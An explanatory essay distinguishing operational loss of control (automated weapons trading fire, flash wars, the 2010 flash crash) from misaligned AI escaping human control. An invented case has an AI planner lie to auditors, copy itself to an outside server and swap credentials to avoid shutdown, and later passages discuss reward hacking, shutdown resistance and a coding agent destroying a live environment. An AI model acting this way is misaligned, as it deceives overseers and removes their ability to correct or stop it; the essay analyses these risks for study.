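# What security writers mean by losing control of AI: military escalation and misaligned systems

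## Two meanings of losing control of AI

Writers on security and defence use "loss of control" for two different dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). In operational loss of control, commanders or governments can no longer steer the use of force because of speed, error, automation or misplaced trust in machines. In misaligned-AI loss of control, people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The phrase appears in journal articles, expert surveys and agreements between governments, and writers do not always specify which danger they mean. The two dangers have different causes and remedies, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

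### Two invented cases

Two states each guard a disputed border with an automated air defence, a network of radars and missile batteries that can identify a threat and fire without waiting for an operator. One night a surveillance drone drifts off course. The western network classifies it as hostile and shoots it down, and the missile crosses the border for a second or two. The eastern network treats the launch as an attack and fires on the battery it came from. The western army has configured its network to protect its batteries, so the network fires on the eastern launchers, and the exchange spreads along the border. Four minutes later a dozen sites are burning. Officers on both sides can see what is happening, but they can switch off only their own network, which would leave their troops under fire if the other side kept shooting. By the time the two governments reach each other by telephone,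 artillery units have joined in.

Both governments wanted to contain the border incident, but they and their officers lost the power to decide how far the fighting went. They lost it through the interaction of two networks, neither of which had goals, and no one else gained it. Both networks did what their makers had specified, so this was not a malfunction, meaning a failure in which a system breaks or errs without pursuing a goal of its own. However, a malfunction could have started the battle as easily as the stray drone did.

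Suppose a defence ministry gives a capable AI system access to its scheduling software and tells it to plan troop and supply movements for a large exercise while keeping readiness figures high. The system finds that the figures rise fastest when it strips fuel and spare parts from units that nobody is measuring. It leaves these transfers out of its daily summaries, and when auditors ask about the missing fuel, it gives them false answers. By the time the staff decide to take it offline, it has copied itself to a contractor's server, where it keeps issuing orders under valid credentials and switches to another set when the staff revoke one.

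In the ministry case, no one has fired a shot, but the ministry has lost the ability to direct, correct or stop a particular piece of software. It has lost that control to the software itself, which keeps pursuing a goal its users never meant to give it. If both armies in the border case could cut the power in the same second, their machines would stop fighting, but the ministry is unable to cut the power to its software.

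The two stories can be compared by asking what the people in each had control of. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that even long discussions of the subject seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they treat it as relative to a person or group and to a level. A western battery commander may have had full control of the battery, because it behaved exactly as configured, while the government above lost control of the crisis. In the ministry, the loss starts at the lowest level, with the tool, and how much other control is lost as a result is an open question. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often assume that losing control of AI systems leads to losing the ability to shape the world, without explaining how. They also hold that people can lose control without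 any AI gaining it, which describes the border battle well.

### The basic vocabulary

An AI system is software that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, plans, decisions or other outputs. Most current systems do this with methods learned from data. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The air defences in the border case are autonomous weapons, but they may contain very little AI, since fixed rules would produce the same battle. The ministry's planner is an AI system but not a weapon.

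Alignment is the match between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended, and misalignment is a gap between them. A system has a goal in this sense if its behaviour tends towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. Misalignment does not by itself amount to loss of control. If the ministry's staff had caught the fuel transfers on the second day and corrected the system, the problem would have been an ordinary fault.

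Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary. Many writers tie misaligned-AI loss of control to AGI, but not all do. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) approach the subject from safety engineering. They found that some researchers mean a misaligned AGI suddenly breaking out of a laboratory, others mean people slowly giving up influence as societies come to depend on AI, and still others mean failures in today's systems.

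An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Barrett and colleagues include both lasting disempowerment of humanity and a collapse too severe for recovery. Neither kind of loss of control is existential by definition. The border battle might end in a ceasefire, and the ministry's trouble might end in a fuel shortage. But a nuclear war that began with a false alarm could threaten civilisation even if no misaligned AI were involved.

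The rest of the vocabulary comes from the study of war. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds therefore depend on the participants' perceptions, and the two sides may not share them. For example, NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in western Bosnia in 1995 for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of this new weapon as a major escalation.

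Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Deliberate escalation happens when a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalation. RAND gives the example of Korea in 1950, when United Nations forces drove north after considering and dismissing the chance that China would intervene, and China entered the war. Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

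Each type of escalation needs a different kind of prevention. Threats can deter an enemy from escalating on purpose, but not one who does not realise there is a choice to make. Inadvertent escalation calls for explaining to the other side where the thresholds lie, and accidental escalation calls for reliable equipment, sound procedures and trained crews. RAND treats the three as ideal types that mix in real events. The border battle is such a mixture, starting with an accident, the stray drone, and continuing with shots that each army had authorised in advance as defence but the other side's network classified as attacks.

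Older texts use these words differently. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1962) warned of a growing danger of "inadvertent war" as nuclear weapons spread. He listed unauthorised behaviour, misunderstood orders, lax discipline and mistakes as causes, which later definitions would mostly class as accidental escalation. The narrower sense of "inadvertent" owes most to the political scientist Barry Posen. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) feared pressures that would push leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". He thought that in a conventional war in Europe, NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt missile submarines in the Arctic for ordinary military reasons. Moscow, losing both its warning and its means of retaliation, might then fear a disarming nuclear strike and use its own weapons while it still could.

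### Where each meaning grew up

The idea of operational loss of control grew out of Cold War work on crises and nuclear accidents. Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder, in one version with 44 rungs. In *On Escalation*, he considered accidental nuclear annihilation unlikely and was more afraid that nations would choose to escalate. RAND objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder" and prefers the image of a treacherous slope, on which people can slip. The record of nuclear accidents gives some support to that image. Sagan, a political scientist, found a series of close calls in formerly classified American archives. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, recounts how the American early-warning system falsely showed an imminent nuclear attack in November 1979, and bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

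Strategists disagreed about whether accidents of this kind take control away from anyone. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and one of the founders of nuclear strategy, wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He argued that an accident becomes a war only when leaders believe that striking an hour sooner brings an enormous advantage. If a country's weapons can survive a surprise attack, its leaders can wait for better evidence, and the other side, knowing this, can wait too. On this view, preventing war requires constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents.

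The historian Marc Trachtenberg went further. He argued that American strategic thought took the idea of statesmen who "lose control" of events from a single episode, the crisis of July 1914, and misread it. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) revives his case. In his view, the German chancellor gave up on peace and let events run, which was an abdication of control rather than a loss of it. Other scholars dispute that reading of 1914, but his objection applies directly to automated weapons. Nobody decides anything during the four minutes of the border battle, but both governments decided in peacetime to let their networks answer fire. This could be called either loss or abdication, but calling it abdication puts the responsibility on the people who configured the networks and suggests looking for the remedy there.

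Security writers still regularly use the operational sense, with or without AI. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described analysts' fear that incidents at sea and in the air could raise tensions until policymakers "lose control and stumble into wars". It added that truly inadvertent wars are rare. Scholars in this tradition could fit AI into their existing framework. For example, Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* uses Posen's analysis of inadvertent escalation to examine whether AI will make such escalation more likely.

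The idea of losing control of a misaligned AI comes from mathematics and computing. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*. His example was military. If the rules for victory in a war game do not match what the country really wants, a machine that works out how to win might choose a policy that secures "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the nation. Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom obeys his order to fetch water until he nearly drowns. The passage is now treated as a forerunner of the field. *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that has long debated AI risk, presents it for its overlap with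 the forum's own concerns.

The British mathematician I. J. Good added a reason why the problem might grow. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. In a 1966 paper he concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a very capable system would have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources whatever its final goal, since both help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control* in 2019. Chin and colleagues summarise his view as being that the central difficulty with advanced AI is ensuring that machines' objectives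 match human values, not intelligence itself. Good and Russell were concerned with keeping a machine under control, whereas Schelling and Posen worried about losing control of a crisis.

Still, the two vocabularies overlapped from the start. In September 1960, four months after Wiener's article, Schelling reviewed novels about accidental war and wrote of the "widespread sensation that the machines are taking over". In the plots he described, wars start or nearly start because of bombs of unknown origin, a stray rocket and a scheming general, and no machine has a goal. Wiener could also sound as if he were describing operational failure. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* the interviewer asked him whether computers might someday get the upper hand. He agreed that the danger was real but called it "essentially intellectual laziness", because people dazzled by the word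 "machine" stop asking what machines can and cannot do. This danger comes from misplaced trust and can arise without a machine having an unintended goal.

### The question

When a security scholar calls the risk of losing control of AI real, or dismisses it as science fiction, it can be unclear which risk the scholar means. Someone who calls it real may be thinking only of the border battle and find the ministry's runaway planner absurd. The scholar who calls it science fiction may be dismissing that planner, or AGI, but still worry a good deal about automated early warning.

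Security writers may be confusing the danger of military escalation with that of misaligned systems, but this hypothesis can be tested only against their texts. A passage that uses evidence about hasty commanders to draw a conclusion about misaligned systems, or the reverse, would support it. A writer who defines the term and keeps to that definition is evidence against it, even if another writer uses the same words for something else, because any confusion is then the mistake of a reader who conflated the two meanings.

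## Questions that tell the two meanings apart

A writer who warns of losing control of AI usually describes something going wrong, or at least proposes a remedy, and either is normally enough to show which danger they mean. Of the five questions below, the early ones settle the clear cases, and the later ones help when a passage is short or vague.

1. *Did any system act on a goal its operators did not give it?* If one did, the passage concerns misalignment, and perhaps misaligned-AI loss of control. A radar that takes a flock of geese for bombers has simply erred, whereas a planning system that hides fuel transfers to keep its figures high is pursuing something.

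2. *Would the harm still occur if every system did exactly what its makers built it to do?* A yes points to the operational meaning, because the trouble then lies in how people deployed the machines or in how the machines affect one another. Barrett and colleagues think this possibility matters a great deal: every AI in an organisation might run exactly as trained and still create a hazard. A no leaves malfunction or misalignment, and the answer about goals separates those two.

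3. *What would restore control?* If the trouble is speed, a pause may be enough. If two governments have misread each other they need a phone call, and if a sensor is faulty somebody has to repair it. When a system works against the people trying to stop it, all of these may fail, and there may be nothing available that works.

4. *How capable must the system be?* Operational loss of control needs no cleverness in the machine, since fixed rules will do. The scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, need systems that can evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures. So a writer who worries that machines are too crude to trust probably means the operational danger, and one who worries that they are becoming too able probably means the other.

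5. *Which safeguard does the writer propose?* Hotlines and longer decision times suggest a worry about crises. Tests for deception and research on alignment suggest a worry about misaligned systems. This question comes last because some safeguards serve both purposes. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a decision before a system acts on it, might catch either a false alarm or a deceptive plan. But a diplomatic communiqué may contain a safeguard and nothing else, and then the reader has to make do with it.

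### Five cases

| | False missile alarm | Two automated defences trading fire | Weapon captured by an enemy | System that games its objective | System that resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal the operators did not give? | No | No | No; the weapon serves its captor | Yes | Yes, unless someone told it to resist |
| Harm even if all systems worked as built? | No; a sensor or program erred | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether "built" means the instruction or the intention | Only if someone built it to resist |
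| What restores control? | Time to check, then a repair | A pause on both sides, probably after a phone call | Recapture, remote disabling or destruction | A corrected objective | Perhaps nothing short of cutting off its computers |
| Capability needed | None | Little; fixed rules suffice | None | Enough to find a loophole | High, outside a laboratory |
| Likely safeguard | Independent sensors, a human in the loop | Hotlines, limits on automatic return fire | Guards, locks and codes | Better objectives, testing, monitoring | Alignment research, limits on access, containment |
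| Meaning | Operational | Operational | Neither | Misalignment; loss of control only if people cannot correct it | Misaligned-AI |

A false missile alarm, such as the one Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved in 1983, is an error by a machine that has no goals. The danger is that people will act on the error.

The captured weapon fits neither meaning. Its owners have lost control of it to someone else, as they would with a stolen car. Neither slowing down the crisis nor building a better-aligned system would help.

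A system that games its objective is harder to classify. In this behavior, which computer scientists call reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving what its makers wanted. It is more sensible to judge the system by what its makers intended than by the objective they wrote, and by that standard it is misaligned. It is not yet out of control, though. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a misaligned system may stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough.

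Resistance to shutdown looks like the clearest case of the misaligned-AI meaning, but people can also build it in deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that somebody could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people ought to have less of it. Weapons designers have a more ordinary reason to build something similar. A missile that ignores radio commands after launch is safe from an enemy's forged orders, but its own side cannot recall it either. Commanders who regret launching it have lost control of it, but the missile has no goal that they did not give it.

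### How other schemes sort the cases

Many writers on AI safety divide loss of control into active and passive. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI systems, and those decisions become so complex or opaque that nobody can practically oversee them or step in. Uuk and colleagues, summarising the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, attribute the passive kind to competitive pressure and strong trust in machines.

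Documents differ on whether "loss of control" covers both the active and passive kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. A footnote limits the discussion to active loss of control and leaves over-reliance mostly to a separate section on human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both passively ceding control and AI systems undermining control in pursuit of their own goals. An estimate of how likely loss of control is under one of these definitions does not apply to the other. Uuk and colleagues also exclude the passive kind from their assessment, so their conclusion that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible" applies to power-seeking systems and not to automated air defence.

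In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts incidents by the response they need. If regaining control would be impossible, only prevention is useful. If it would be extremely costly, the incident can still be managed, and Gruetzemacher divides these incidents into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. An accidental incident arises from the way people and systems depend on each other. People may have relied on AI for so long that they cannot agree to switch it off, or several systems may interact faster than anyone can supervise or enter a runaway competition for resources such as electricity.

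The two types need different remedies because only an adversary adapts. An accidental incident ends when someone breaks the connection between the systems, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which engineers prepare in advance and which trip automatically and reset quickly, as when a stock exchange halts trading or a nuclear reactor shuts itself down. Against an adversary, officials would authorise stronger measures step by step. They would keep these in place until they had removed the threat, because a contained system might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. At the most extreme, governments would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic side effects.

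In this scheme, the border battle in the first section is an accidental incident, and the ministry's runaway planner is an adversarial one. The scheme therefore nearly matches the distinction between the operational and misaligned-AI meanings, but two of its words can mislead readers from security studies. "Accidental" covers the whole border battle here, though in RAND's vocabulary only the opening shot at a stray drone comes near to an accident. "Escalatory" describes what people do to the AI system, not states escalating against each other. The comparison with a stock exchange is also weak in one respect, because an exchange has one operator with authority over all the trading, while two hostile armies have no such operator unless they have made some agreement beforehand.

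An older scheme divides AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure. In a 2019 article for Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that sorting risks into only the first two overlooks structure, meaning the ways a technology changes the situation decision-makers face. Under this scheme, the captured weapon is misuse. The border battle is largely structural, since each army automated its defences partly because the other might fire first. A faulty warning satellite and a system that resists shutdown both count as accidents, because in each case a machine behaved in a way nobody intended. The scheme helps show why two sensible governments might build something dangerous, but it does not separate malfunction from misalignment. Chin and colleagues list a later version that does, with misuse, misalignment and structural risks as its categories.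 They add that people usually connect "loss of control" with misalignment.

### The Apollo Research review

The most systematic review of what people mean by the phrase is by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They collected 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and looked for scenarios, told either as a story or as a detailed argument about how an AI system could cause some outcome. Each scenario also had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a United States Senate bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios did, and 12 of those had outcomes concrete enough for the reviewers to estimate their economic cost.

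Most of the 130 works never used the phrase "loss of control". The reviewers decided which scenarios counted, so the number 40 reflects the breadth of four official definitions and is weak evidence of how the original writers use the term.

They turned to scenarios because the definitions disagreed. The European code refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read broadly, that already covers a system that cheats on a test. The 2025 International AI Safety Report required that people have no clear path to regaining control, and no system then on the market came close to meeting that condition.

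Stix and colleagues graded the concrete scenarios on two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From these they built three grades:

- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing.
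- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* covers events that are permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The reviewers set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a 2011 United States government risk assessment. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, and the other four were strict and ended in extinction. None was a deviation, the lowest grade, and the reviewers concluded that deviations should not count as loss of control.

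The reviewers acknowledge that the estimates behind these grades are rough. They priced human extinction at $543.5 trillion by averaging the world's total wealth with an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000. On their logarithmic cost scale, a war costing $5.5 trillion scores about 86 out of 100 and extinction scores about 100, even though they priced extinction at roughly a hundred times as much.

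They also used the same dollar figure for severity and for persistence, because the literature gave them too little information to estimate persistence separately. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal of their chart, which leaves no place on it for an event that is severe but brief. A nuclear exchange after a false alarm could be such an event, since it might be over within hours, with no rogue system left to contain. The reviewers list such cases as a subject for further research.

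One of the eight bounded scenarios, a story by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, is military. An AI system misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. China responds quickly, both sides mobilise AI-directed forces, and other countries in the region deploy autonomous defences with very little oversight. The systems interpret threats through incompatible models, and "control slips from human hands". By the five questions, this is operational loss of control, because the first system made a mistake, the story gives none of the others a goal of its own, and a pause and a telephone call might have stopped the skirmishes early on.

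The same grade also includes a scenario in which an AI system hacks into other computers, runs illicit copies of itself and steals billions of dollars to bribe people into approving its work. The grade "bounded" indicates roughly how bad a scenario is and how hard it would be to contain, but not whether the danger is military escalation or a misaligned system.

In its discussion of causes, the review by Stix and colleagues does separate the two dangers, naming misalignment and "pure malfunction" as possible triggers. Their example of a pure malfunction is two older language models that, when asked about a very rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. They also use "malfunction" on its own to cover both triggers. They argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger, since nobody can show in advance that a complex system will never break. In work based on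 this review, "loss of control" may therefore not involve a system with its own aims.

They also argue that loss of control is implausible unless a system malfunctions in one of these two ways. The border battle is a problem for that claim because neither network malfunctioned. One could reply that a network that drags its government into an unwanted war must have had the wrong objective and so was misaligned, but this stretches "misalignment" to cover every badly configured machine.

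Finally, the reviewers checked whether other safety-critical industries could supply a definition. Defence could not, because its documents use the phrase for several unrelated things. In American defence documents, loss of control can refer to:

- an enemy gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon
- information that someone has lost, stolen or compromised
- mishaps and near-mishaps in air combat
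- interference with command and control

Other industries use the phrase no more consistently. In aviation it often means that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a missing radioactive source. So when a defence document mentions loss of control, the reader should first consider that it may mean neither of the two dangers from AI, as with the captured weapon in the table.

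### Where the line blurs

Passive loss of control is the hardest case for the five questions, because much of the military meaning falls under it. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to check it has passively given up control, and so has a government whose warning system reaches conclusions that nobody on duty can follow. The term "general-purpose AI" in the official definitions does not separate the two meanings for long either. If each army in the border battle replaced its network with a general-purpose AI agent under the same orders, the fighting might go exactly as before.

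Chin and colleagues widen the overlap further. They argue that to set and achieve goals, people need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinate parts whose goals fit their own. If any of these fails, people lose some control, whether or not a machine gains any.

In one of their examples, an AI border-monitoring system makes too many errors to be reliable. The government feels that it has lost control of the frontier and sends in battle-ready troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring state may see the troops as an act of aggression, and hostilities that neither side wanted may follow. The original fault was modest and repairable, and the attempt to regain control caused the greater loss of it. The questions make this case fairly easy to classify, since no system had a goal of its own and RAND would call the result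 inadvertent escalation. The example suggests that a reader who asks what would restore control should also ask how the other side would see the remedy.

Chin and colleagues' definition of misalignment is a stronger objection to the question about goals. They use the word for any part of an organisation whose goals do not fit the whole. Two managers are misaligned, for example, if one keeps hiring staff to raise output and the other keeps dismissing them to cut costs. By that standard the air-defence networks were misaligned too, because they protected their batteries while their governments wanted to contain the incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports this reading, since it counts a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one as a source of misalignment.

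Chin and colleagues also argue that one event can have more than one correct description. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. An investigator could say that the seal lacked the capacity to cope with low temperatures, or that the aim of launching quickly conflicted with the aim of launching safely.

If "misaligned" can describe a badly configured air defence system, asking about goals will not distinguish that system from the ministry's planner. The question about restoring control still can, provided the reader asks what prevents people from shutting the system down. The obstacle is enemy fire in the border battle and the software itself in the ministry. In passive loss of control, the obstacle is dependence. An army may be unable to operate without the system, or nobody may understand it well enough to see that it needs stopping. "Nothing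 available" can be a true answer in the passive case too, so it does not by itself show that a machine is resisting anyone.

The question about what makers built a system to do runs into a similar problem in a real incident. In December 2025, an AI coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, received a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as "working as designed". Chin and colleagues describe the same outage as an AI system resetting some of its owner's goals, using authority people had inadvertently given it.

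Both descriptions are defensible, because "built to do" can refer to the permissions people gave the agent or to the result they wanted. Permissions are a poor guide, since somebody's settings allow almost anything a system manages to do. Judged by the result people wanted, the agent was slightly misaligned. The company got its service back, so this was not loss of control in the sense of the 2026 safety report.

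Bollinger and colleagues also describe a slower process, in which the answers change over time. In what they call institutional compromise, an organisation legitimately deploys an AI system, which then optimises beyond its intended limits. They contrast this with a power-seeking agent that escapes and gathers resources. They found that people tend to oversee such agents less closely as the agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority that they never meant to give.

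In the early months of this story, the problem is misplaced trust, not an unintended goal. If the organisation is an army, that problem falls under the operational meaning. If the system later starts to pursue something its operators did not want, and they can no longer correct it, the misaligned-AI meaning applies as well. The questions still work here, but a reader has to ask them separately about each stage and may get different answers.

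## Escalation at machine speed and the idea of a flash war

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. The name refers to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes while computers did much of the trading. The exchange of fire between the two air-defence networks on the disputed border is a small flash war.

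### How the escalation would work

An army that expects missiles to arrive within seconds has no time to refer each one to an officer, so its engineers decide in advance how the system will respond. Altmann and Sauer (2017) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that defences on ships and around bases have long been able to find, track and shoot at incoming missiles or mortar shells without waiting for a human decision. These defences are mostly stationary and fire at objects rather than people. Automatic fire becomes more dangerous when the system may also target whatever launched the missile, because the other side then has a reason to fire back.

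The other side has a rule too, and neither army knows the other's. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon before joining CNAS, explained why in a 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Competitors do not share their algorithms, and an enemy can exploit a system that behaves predictably. Each army can therefore test its system only against guesses about the enemy's, not against the real system. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones facing each other at close range in a crisis. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or one sudden manoeuvre, could cause them to start shooting.

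Supervisors might stop a runaway exchange if they had time to understand it. Scharre uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how long that can take. Within 13 seconds several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had reacted, but none of this addressed the cause. Although the operators were watching their instruments throughout, they took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Scharre calls such systems "tightly coupled", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, meaning that one failure sets off the next with no slack in between.

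In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses the security dilemma to explain why states are tempted to field weapons too fast to supervise. In this dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Scharre quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, who asked in 2016 how America should respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Keeping a person in the loop slows an army down, and its commanders can't be sure the enemy has accepted the same delay. Even if every army would prefer to fight at a human pace, each might give that up for fear of being slower than its enemy.

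### The arithmetic of a runaway exchange

Suppose that two states, East and West, each have a system that responds to any attack with one 1.5 times as large. East's forces do something minor by mistake, which we count as one unit. West's system responds with 1.5 units, East's responds to that with 2.25, and so on, at one response a second. The *n*th response is 1.5ⁿ units, and the eighteenth is the first to exceed 1,000.

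| Response | Size if each is 1.5 times the last | Size if each is 0.8 times the last | Time elapsed, one second each | Time elapsed, ten minutes' review each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 second | 10 minutes |
| 5th | 7.6 | 0.33 | 5 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 10th | 58 | 0.11 | 10 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 18th | 1,478 | 0.02 | 18 seconds | 3 hours |

If each system responds with 0.8 times what it received, the exchange dies out, and the responses together never total more than four times the original act, even though the systems are as fast and unsupervised as before. Speed determines how long people have to intervene, but whether the exchange grows or shrinks depends on the multiplier.

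Both programs obey their instructions throughout, as the networks in the border battle did. The same factor of 1.5 could arise without anyone choosing to escalate, if both armies ordered strict like-for-like replies but their sensors overestimated incoming attacks by half.

The two multipliers need not match either, because only their product matters. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* recounts a 2011 example involving two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program priced a textbook on fly genetics at 1.27059 times the rival's price, and the other always undercut the first slightly, at 0.9983 times its price. Together, the two rules still raised the price by about 27% in every round. The price climbed for weeks, apparently unnoticed, and passed $23 million before one of the sellers stepped in. At that rate, a $100 book would take about 52 rounds to reach the same price.

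With ten minutes of human review before each response, the same growth takes three hours. That is long enough for two governments to telephone each other, but if the reviewing officers approve every response because it follows the rule, the eighteenth response is still 1,478 units.

Real forces would depart from this model, most obviously because they run out of ammunition. The curve would flatten when the launchers were empty, but by then the weapons would already have been fired.

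### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day because of bad economic news from Europe. In the afternoon an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The contracts were E-minis, a kind of bet on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The official report on the crash found that the program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours. The firm could have set the program to take account of price and time, but had not.

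High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly sold them on. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports from the official findings that the firm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. All the sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings, rather than trade in and out, sold about 80,000 in total, while the corresponding buyers took only 50,000. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the exchange, told a Senate committee that the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second.

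At 2.45 and 28 seconds the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover, although the firm's program kept selling until 2.51. Ordinary shares had no such mechanism and kept falling after the E-mini had stopped falling, a contrast that the exchange's owner, CME Group, emphasized. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m. about two billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands.

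*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), put the sudden part of the fall at more than 5% within minutes. The figure of nearly 10%, common in writing about war, includes what the Dow Jones index had already lost that day.

People still dispute the cause. Chilton held that there was no single culprit. In 2015 American prosecutors indicted a London trader for manipulating the market with algorithms, and a CFTC official called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. The most useful finding for the comparison with war comes from *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records, which found that the high-frequency traders traded on 6 May the same way they had on the three days before. Their usual behaviour helped produce a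 crash only when an unusual sale met a nervous market.

### From the stock exchange to the battlefield

The Defense One essay already used the phrase "flash war" in April 2015, with a cyber conflict as its example. Country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information, B's automatic defences trace the intrusion and strike back, and A's defences do the same in return. The losses trip further automatic thresholds until the espionage becomes a cyber war.

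Scharre has done most to develop the idea. His 2016 report compared the human supervisor of a high-speed market to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car, who has a steering wheel but is really a passenger. Regulators responded to the flash crash with circuit breakers, which pause trading, and more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre wrote that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'". He repeated the warning in *A Million Mistakes a Second*, published in Foreign Policy in 2018.

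He also argued that automation makes mistakes larger because a fleet of identical machines can all make the same one. A frightened soldier may shoot at the wrong target, but thousands of soldiers will not all make that mistake in the same way.

The missing regulator makes war more dangerous than a market, but other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading firms must trade to earn money, while armies spend nearly all their time not shooting and train to hold fire. Leaders also like to keep their options open. Scharre concedes in his 2021 article that militaries want systems they can trust and effective control of their own forces, which he considers a real force against the trend. War also has physical limits. An order to sell arrives in milliseconds and costs almost nothing, while a missile takes minutes to cross a border and an army has only so many of them. Cyber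 operations are much closer to trading in both respects, which may be why the Defense One essay uses them.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American military research organisation CNA, is more dismissive. It argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook how militaries use force, since the weapon is one part of a larger process, and it finds that the real risk is low. But it measures that risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and fratricide, and a force could keep both low and still draw its government into a war.

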